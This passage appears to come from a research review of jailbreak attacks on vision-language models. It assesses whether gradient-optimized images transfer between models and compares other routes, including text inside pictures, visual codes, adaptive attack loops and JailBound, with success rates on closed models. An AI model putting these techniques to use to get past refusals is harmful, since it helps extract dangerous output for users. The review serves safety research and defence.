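The table compares these papers with the 2024 study on the criteria that determine whether a result counts as transfer. "Effect of the image" means how much the optimized image raises the success rate over the text alone or the unoptimized image.

| Test | Surrogates | Held-out targets | One image for many requests | No-attack baseline | Effect of the image | Learns from the target |
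|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 1 or 8 | up to 29 open | yes | yes | none visible, except on near-copies | no |
| Lin and colleagues (FORCE) | 1 | 5 open, 3 closed | apparently not | no | unknown | no |
| Cui and colleagues (UltraBreak), open models | 1 | 5 | yes | yes | 2 to 62 points on AdvBench | no |
| Cui and colleagues (UltraBreak), closed models | 1 | 5 | yes | yes | unknown; text and image together, −10 to +14 points | no |
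| Zhang and colleagues (Jailbreak Connectivity) | 1, plus classifiers | 2 open, 2 closed | in one test | open models only | unknown on closed models | yes |
| *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations* | 1 CLIP model | 3 open, 3 closed | no | MiniGPT-4 only | 15 points on MiniGPT-4 | no |
| *Seeing No Evil* | 1 | 1 open, 3 closed | yes | no | unknown | no |

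## How were the results received, and what has been read into them?

Researchers have mostly accepted that ordinary image jailbreaks rarely transfer between VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues tested one kind of attack on small open models, and they never claimed that attackers can't use images against closed ones. Other kinds of image attack do work on closed models.

### One study with two titles

Schaeffer and colleagues released the study on 21 July 2024 as *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* That December they presented it at several workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They gave a talk under the original title on 14 December, at a workshop on building multimodal models responsibly. At another workshop, on safe and trustworthy agents, they had a poster called *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language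 Models*. They gave the public preprint this new title on 16 December, and the study appeared under the same title as a poster at ICLR 2025.

The July and December abstracts are identical, so the new title doesn't seem to reflect a change in the findings, but it does change the emphasis. The original title suggests that image jailbreaks transfer under some conditions and that the study identifies them, which fits the experiments on near-copies. The new title puts the failures first. It is still careful, since failing to find transferable jailbreaks is a weaker result than showing that none exist. The final version keeps the old title as the heading of its results section, so it helps to search for both titles when tracing the study's influence.

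The July version also has a plot that names the models in each ensemble of eight. In one ensemble, every model used CLIP. The image optimized against it failed on the other three Prismatic models with CLIP, all of which had larger language models than any in the ensemble, so sharing a vision backbone with all eight attacked models wasn't enough for transfer. The list for another ensemble includes the same Gemma model twice, which may be a labelling error or may mean the ensemble had only seven different models.

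There seems to have been little public discussion of the study outside academic papers, so its reception is easiest to trace through later research.

### How later papers use the result

People who design attacks treat the negative result as a problem to solve. Lin and colleagues cite it in their paper on FORCE, and the UltraBreak paper also aims to overcome poor transfer. These citations are weak support for the result, because anyone proposing a new attack has a reason to say that the old ones fail. It is much better evidence when such teams rerun older attacks and report a baseline.

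Gupta and colleagues treat the result as a fact to explain, and they state it more confidently as their paper goes on. In the abstract, two studies "reported being unable" to transfer image jailbreaks. In the introduction, image jailbreaks "seemingly do not transfer", and by the section on VLMs, they "do not transfer". All three statements rest on the same evidence, the 2024 study and the smaller one by Rando and colleagues.

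Gupta and colleagues also use the result as a premise. They summarize their argument in a table comparing data-space and representation-space attacks on four types of model. For representation-space attacks on VLMs, the table relies entirely on the two earlier studies. This part of the argument would be weaker if those studies had found only that images optimized in one way don't transfer.

UltraBreak makes this a real concern, because its image transferred even though it passed through the usual vision backbone and connector. An explanation based on where images enter the model needs to account for that result. Gupta and colleagues could reply that those models happen to have similar representations, but nobody seems to have measured this.

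Short summaries also omit the study's limits. The one-line summary on Schaeffer's website is that image-based jailbreaks "don't transfer well" between VLMs. That's a fair summary of the experiments, but it omits that the attackers used gradients to optimize the images. Without that detail, "image-based jailbreak" could also describe a photograph of a handwritten request.

### What the 2024 study claimed

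Schaeffer and colleagues write in bold type in the introduction that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They describe the study as a serious effort that was largely unsuccessful. The bolded sentence was already in the July version, so they didn't add it in response to later criticism.

They also explain why they tried essentially one optimization method: they didn't have enough computing power to explore more sophisticated attacks.

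Another limitation is that the study tested only small open VLMs of that period. A reader could easily miss this, because Schaeffer and colleagues introduce their subject as a class of VLMs that includes Claude 3, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. Three of the authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but the study didn't include attacks on Claude or any other closed model. The results don't show how those closed models would have responded, and they are even less informative about later versions.

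Some of the study's wording could lead readers to overestimate what it showed. In the abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that VLMs "may be more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks" than language models and image classifiers. In the introduction, they drop the "may". Both sentences cover gradient-based attacks for any purpose, but the experiments tested only universal jailbreaks.

The researchers still recommended that developers try to detect image jailbreaks as they arrive and make VLMs more robust, because they had easily jailbroken every VLM they attacked directly. They also asked whether image and text jailbreaks work through the same circuits inside a VLM. If they do, the difference in transfer would have to come from how each attack reaches those circuits, which would support the idea that the connector keeps image jailbreaks from transferring.

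### Images that change what a model sees

An attacker can alter a photograph so that a model misdescribes it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a picture of a panda as a dog after the researchers altered it to resemble a dog in the models' internal features. The researchers uploaded the picture through the ordinary websites.

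This kind of attack often works on current closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of original and target pictures. The best earlier method averaged about 45% on the same models. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the success rate was 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7.

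The percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. Researchers usually score how closely the model's description matches the target picture and count scores that reach a chosen threshold as successes. With a strict threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 3% to 15% of the time on closed models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* had reported rates above 90% for its own attack on older models, but that attack succeeded at most about 3% of the time in this stricter test. The models had also changed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

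Many of the strict failures are probably partial successes. With the stronger attack, the average similarity between the description and the target ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 across models. In one example of a partial success from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the researchers altered a picture of a waterbird to resemble scissors, and the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

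None of this contradicts the failure of jailbreaks to transfer. An attacker who wants a VLM to identify an image as a dog can imitate features that every good VLM recognizes, and doesn't have to overcome a refusal. A jailbreak does have to overcome refusal, and it has no obvious features to imitate, because no ordinary photograph means "comply with whatever the user asks".

Experiments in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* support this explanation. The images that failed tended to contain evenly spread noise without recognizable details, and closed models often described them as blurry or abstract. Matching whole pictures brought the altered image closest to the target, as measured by the attacked models, but gave the worst results on closed models. Matching random crops worked better, apparently because it put recognizable pieces of the target into the image.

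These attacks do contradict the broader suggestion that VLMs are more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks, because they use gradients from open models and succeed on closed VLMs. Some evidence of this existed before the 2024 study. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* cites an earlier attack of this type that succeeded 22% of the time on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The suggestion would have been safer if limited to jailbreaks.

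Changing what a model recognizes in an image might still help to jailbreak it, for example by making a harmless picture look relevant to a harmful request. A similar approach produced the modest gain on MiniGPT-4 in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations*.

### Harmful text inside a picture

A much simpler approach, used by FigStep, is to write the harmful request in the picture, which needs no surrogate model.

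Attackers can also disguise the request in a visual code. Promptfoo's *Visual Modality Jailbreaks Bypass VLM Safety Alignment*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a study in which this worked for 40.9% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for a text code. The 40.9% figure counts a request as a success if any of five attempts worked, so the comparison is fair only if the text code also had five attempts. On Gemini 3 Flash, the visual code succeeded up to 97.5% of the time.

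These pictures work on different models because the models can read or decode them. An attacker doesn't have to find a pixel pattern that happens to affect one connector, so there's little chance of overfitting to a particular model. Each picture also carries its own request, whereas the 2024 study looked for one image that would work with many typed requests. The success of written text is therefore compatible with the failure of optimized images, and Chen and colleagues found both in the same set of tests.

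Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* shows that a model may still refuse a harmful request after it becomes able to read it. The researchers gave GPT-4o pictures of harmful requests in tiny text, then optimized the pictures to make the text easier for the model to read. Before optimization, GPT-4o complied with none of the 50 requests. It couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in 10. After optimization, reading failures fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and the model complied with only one request.

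The optimization changed what GPT-4o could see without getting past its refusals, which shows that an attack on perception isn't automatically a jailbreak. It worked better on Claude with heavily blurred text, raising the success rate by 28 points. Before optimization, Claude had returned nothing for 39 of the 50 pictures, so those failures didn't show that it would refuse the requests if it could read them.

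### Attacks that learn from the target's answers

The 2024 study also did not test attacks that adjust to the target's replies, such as Jailbreak Connectivity. With enough attempts, an attacker using one may not need transfer.

*VERA-V* (2025) describes an attack in which a language model generates combinations of text and pictures and learns from the target's replies. It also tests whether the finished attacks work on other models. Attacks developed on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time on the larger GPT-4o and more often on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL (62%) and InternVL3 (66%). Those developed on GPT-4o succeeded more than half the time on both open models.

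This is transfer of a kind, so "multimodal jailbreaks don't transfer" would be too broad a conclusion. But the attacks include text as well as pictures, and the attacker's model searches for combinations that make the target comply, without using the target's gradients to adjust individual pixels. Such attacks probably rely on meaning that many models can interpret. They are more like a cleverly worded request than a picture of optimized noise, so their success is weak evidence about whether the noise would transfer.

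A developer can also weaken many picture-based attacks by scanning images for harmful text before the model receives them. *VERA-V* reports that in a test with 50 harmful requests on Qwen2.5-VL, such scanning sharply reduced the success of older methods, while its own attack remained the strongest. Repeated queries also give a developer the chance to notice an attack in progress. Optimizing an image on an open model gives no such warning, which is a large part of why transfer would be so useful to an attacker.

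### A result that is harder to reconcile

*JailBound* (2025) is closer to the attacks that failed in 2024. It uses information from inside an open VLM to optimize changes to both the image and the text, then tests the result on closed models. It reports success rates of 75% on GPT-4o, 70% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper concludes that modern VLMs share weaknesses in how they process images and text together, which is nearly the opposite of the suggestion that VLMs are unusually robust to transfer.

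The conflict may be smaller than it looks. *JailBound*'s attack also changes the text, so the image might contribute little to its success on closed models, as happened with UltraBreak on LLaVA-1.6. *JailBound* reports transfer rates 20 to 45 points higher than those of other attacks, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the image from that of the text. Running the altered text with an unaltered image would separate them. If the success rates then fell sharply, *JailBound* would be one of the strongest cases of image transfer to closed models.
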